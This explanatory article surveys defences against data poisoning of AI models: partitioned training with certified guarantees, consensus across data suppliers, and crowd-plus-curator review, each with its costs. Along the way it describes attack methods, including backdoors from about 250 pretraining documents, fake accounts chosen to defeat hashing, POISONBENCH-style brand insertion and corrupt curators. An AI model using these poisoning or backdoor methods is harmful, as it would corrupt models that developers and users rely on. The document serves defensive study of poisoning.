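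A guarantee against 22 poisoned examples is little use if one person can contribute 100. Those examples would reach about 63 parts if they were spread at random over 100. The developer can prevent this by hashing the contributor's account name instead of the example, so that all of one contributor's data goes into the same part. In the stop-sign example, 22 hostile contributors then can't change the answer, however much they write.

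But the guarantee is now measured in accounts, so 23 false ones may be enough to defeat it. Each must fall into a different part that voted for the right answer, and must supply enough poison to change that part's model. An attacker who knows the hash function can try different account names until each falls into a suitable part. If the developer assigns accounts randomly and in secret, some will share a part, and the attacker will need about 40. At ten cents per account, this raises the cost from $2.30 to $4. Grouping data by contributor therefore works only if accounts are expensive to fake.

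*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) also measures an attack by the number of hostile contributors. In federated learning, participants such as phones or hospitals train a shared model without handing over their data. Cao, Jia and Gong trained 500 models, each with ten participants drawn at random from 1,000, and combined the models' predictions by vote. With 20 hostile participants among the 1,000, the method guaranteed the right answer for 88% of handwritten digits.

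Because a participant can help to train several models, the calculation differs from the one for separate parts. If *m* of *n* participants are hostile and each model uses *k* of them, the share of models with at least one hostile participant is

1 − C(*n* − *m*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* participants from *n*. With the numbers above, this is about 18%. In the worst case, all those models switch from the winner to the runner-up, so the winner's lead must exceed about 37 percentage points. Cao and colleagues include fake participants in their threat model, so all 20 could be the same person.

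### Why this is hard for language models

Levine and Feizi trained each of their digit models in about 20 seconds, but splitting the pretraining data of a large language model would be impractical. The largest model in the 250-document experiments had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents would require splitting that data into at least 500 parts. With 500 parts, each would have 520 million tokens, enough for a model with 26 million parameters at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. The developer would have to run 500 tiny models for every answer instead of one large one. Full-size models would not do much better, because each would still learn from only 0.2% of the text.

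The guarantee may be far too cautious, since it assumes that one poisoned example is enough to change a model. If 250 poisoned documents are split at random into 100 parts, each model is trained on two or three of them on average. In the pretraining experiments, even 100 did not reliably create a backdoor. If it takes about as many documents to backdoor a small model as a large one, the attacker would have to supply thousands, although nobody has tested this for models trained on such small parts.

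Splitting is much more practical in fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, divided 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 parts and trained a small add-on to the same open one-billion-parameter model on each part. This took less than two hours on a single graphics processor. For the median test question, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the system call a wrong tool. The system's accuracy was 67%, compared with 40% before fine-tuning.

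On one processor, the system took 150 seconds to answer instead of 0.3, because the 500 versions had to run one after another. Running them in parallel would restore the speed but require much more hardware. Training only the model's last three layers made answers about six times faster but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

Longer answers are harder to protect because each word depends on the ones before it. In tests with preference data split into 20 parts, simple voting guaranteed that one poisoned comparison could not change the first six tokens or so of an answer. Against nine poisoned comparisons, the guarantee covered less than one token on average. Ruling out a particular harmful text was easier. That guarantee covered 20 to 25 tokens against one poisoned comparison, and eight or nine tokens against nine poisoned comparisons.

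Ghitu and Wicker also tested the *POISONBENCH* attack that plants a company's name in a chatbot's answers. With 10% of the preference data poisoned, a single model mentioned Tesla in 48.9% of tests. When 20 models voted on each token, the rate fell to 5.7%. Each of the 20 models' data was still about 10% poisoned, but it contained only a twentieth as many poisoned comparisons. Voting also tends to suppress a word that most of the models would not choose at that point. But all 20 started from the same pretrained model, so if that model already had a backdoor, they could all vote for the attacker's answer.

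Using fewer models also saves money. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) reports that analysing each model more closely can give stronger guarantees when the training data is split into few parts. The paper covers only false labels, and its exact results are for very wide neural networks.

### Learning what the sources agree on

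Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, trained a separate model on each source's data, had these models write new answers together, and trained a final model on those answers. Only the final model has to run afterwards, so a developer who buys data from several companies does not have to keep running many models.

In the simplest version, the program gives each possible next word the lowest probability that any of the models assigns it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. Suppose two models complete a sentence about cars, and one has learned to promote Tesla.

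| Next word | Poisoned model | Clean model | Average | Lowest, rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla | 60% | 2% | 31% | 5% |
| Toyota | 20% | 50% | 35% | 48% |
| Ford | 20% | 48% | 34% | 48% |

Averaging leaves nearly a third of the probability on Tesla, while taking the lowest value removes most of the bias. However, this also lets any single supplier, including a hostile one, suppress a word by making its model give that word a low probability. A second version compares each model with the original and keeps only the changes that go in the same direction for every source.

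Narang and colleagues report that the method suppressed unwanted behaviour and kept useful skills, including in a test of subliminal learning. The developer doesn't need to know what the poison does. But the method assumes the developer knows where each example came from, and that more sources teach the useful skill than any one unwanted behaviour. An attacker who secretly owns several suppliers can break the second assumption. The final model also lacks a guarantee like Levine and Feizi's, because every source can influence the text the model trains on.

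An earlier method needs only one model throughout. In *Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (2018), Hayes and Ohrimenko divided 20,000 credit-card records among ten imaginary organisations and had one of them falsely link single men with missed payments. The organisations still got a more accurate model by pooling their data, so they would have accepted it if they had checked only overall accuracy. Training the model to ignore patterns specific to one organisation removed the false link. This training could also remove some honest knowledge, such as what the model learns from the only hospital in a group that treats a rare disease.

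### The crowd proposes and curators approve

An organisation can combine the two defences without a special training method. Contributors propose items and other contributors rate them. Curators then decide what to admit, and the public can inspect the result before anyone trains on it. OpenAssistant's volunteers and moderators came fairly close to this arrangement, but the moderators mainly dealt with messages that others had reported. In Steinhardt and colleagues' setting, the manager does the curators' job alone.

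An outside attacker has to get poisoned items past both the crowd and the curators. If the crowd rejects half of them and the curators reject 80% of the rest, only one in ten gets through. But the second review adds little if both groups look for the same faults.

An attacker with many accounts can rate their own proposals highly, but the curators can still reject them. Overwhelming the curators with submissions may be easier. If 600 accounts each submit 100 items, reading them at one minute per item takes 1,000 hours and costs $20,000 at $20 an hour, while the accounts may have cost $60. Limiting new accounts to ten submissions each reduces the reading cost to $2,000. False accounts can also vote down honest proposals, so the curators should read a random sample of what the crowd rejected.

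A corrupt curator can't openly add an item that nobody proposed, but can open an account, propose the item and then approve it. Requiring a second curator's approval makes this harder, and a public record of who proposed, rated and approved each item lets outsiders look for suspicious patterns. A curator can still reject honest work, so contributors need a way to appeal to someone else.

Public inspection works much better for small datasets. Suppose 1,000 volunteers each read 100 random items. They would read each item in a dataset of 10,000 about ten times, but in a dataset of ten million with 250 poisoned items, they would see a poisoned one only two or three times in total, and might not recognise it. Publishing a dataset, however, also shows attackers what its curators accept, and privacy or copyright may prevent publication.

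### Choosing a design

The table compares the three designs. Each cell gives the main protection, followed by its cost.

| Attacker | Crowd | Curated | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outsider who submits poison | Several people judge each item. Cost: repeated work | Curators or filters reject it. Cost: reading time and lost data | Crowd and curators both review it. Cost: both kinds of work |
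| One person with many accounts | Identity checks and random assignment. Cost: privacy and lost contributors | Accounts have no vote. Cost: few people decide | Checked items show which raters to trust. Cost: many more ratings |
| Paid group of real people | Random assignment and secret votes. Cost: less choice for contributors | Curators review their work. Cost: reading time | Curators check a sample of what the group approved. Cost: extra review |
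| Corrupt curator | No curator can overrule the vote, but the platform's operator might. Cost: an independent recount | Second approval and outside audits. Cost: slower work | Second approval and a public record. Cost: slower work and less privacy |
| Someone who alters approved data | Hashes and signed releases. Cost: harmless changes also fail | The same | The same |
| Supplier of harmless-looking poison | Clean data from others dilutes it, unless it is a backdoor. Cost: more data | Limits on each supplier. Cost: more suppliers to manage | Separate models show what suppliers agree on. Cost: extra training |

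The combined design would cost less than $1,000 for a dataset of 1,000 sentences about acceptable behaviour, not counting the cost of writing the sentences and checking the labellers' identities. Fifty invited people could each label 100 sentences, giving five labels per sentence. At ten seconds per label, this would take about 14 hours in total and cost $280 at $20 an hour. Two curators who each spent a minute reading every sentence would add 33 hours and $670.

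Curators of a crowd-labelled dataset should look for manipulation and leave honest disagreements alone. If they overrule the crowd whenever they disagree with it about what is acceptable, the dataset will reflect only their own values. They can publish the split of votes with each sentence and invite labellers from every country where people will use the model. Partitioned training would be useless here, because dividing 1,000 sentences into 100 parts would leave only ten in each.

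Checking every document in a web-scale corpus by hand is too expensive. At one minute per judgement, five crowd judgements on each of 260 million documents would cost about $430 million, and having a curator read each document once would cost $87 million. A small random sample would be affordable but would almost certainly miss 250 poisoned documents. The developer therefore has to rely mainly on approved sources, automatic filters, hashes and limits on how much each website can contribute. Curators can choose the sources and test the filters with planted examples.

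The developer can then spend more on the data for fine-tuning. Two curators could read 50,000 examples for about $33,000, and the developer could train separate add-ons for different suppliers. But fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor, so the developer still has to treat the pretrained model as possibly poisoned.
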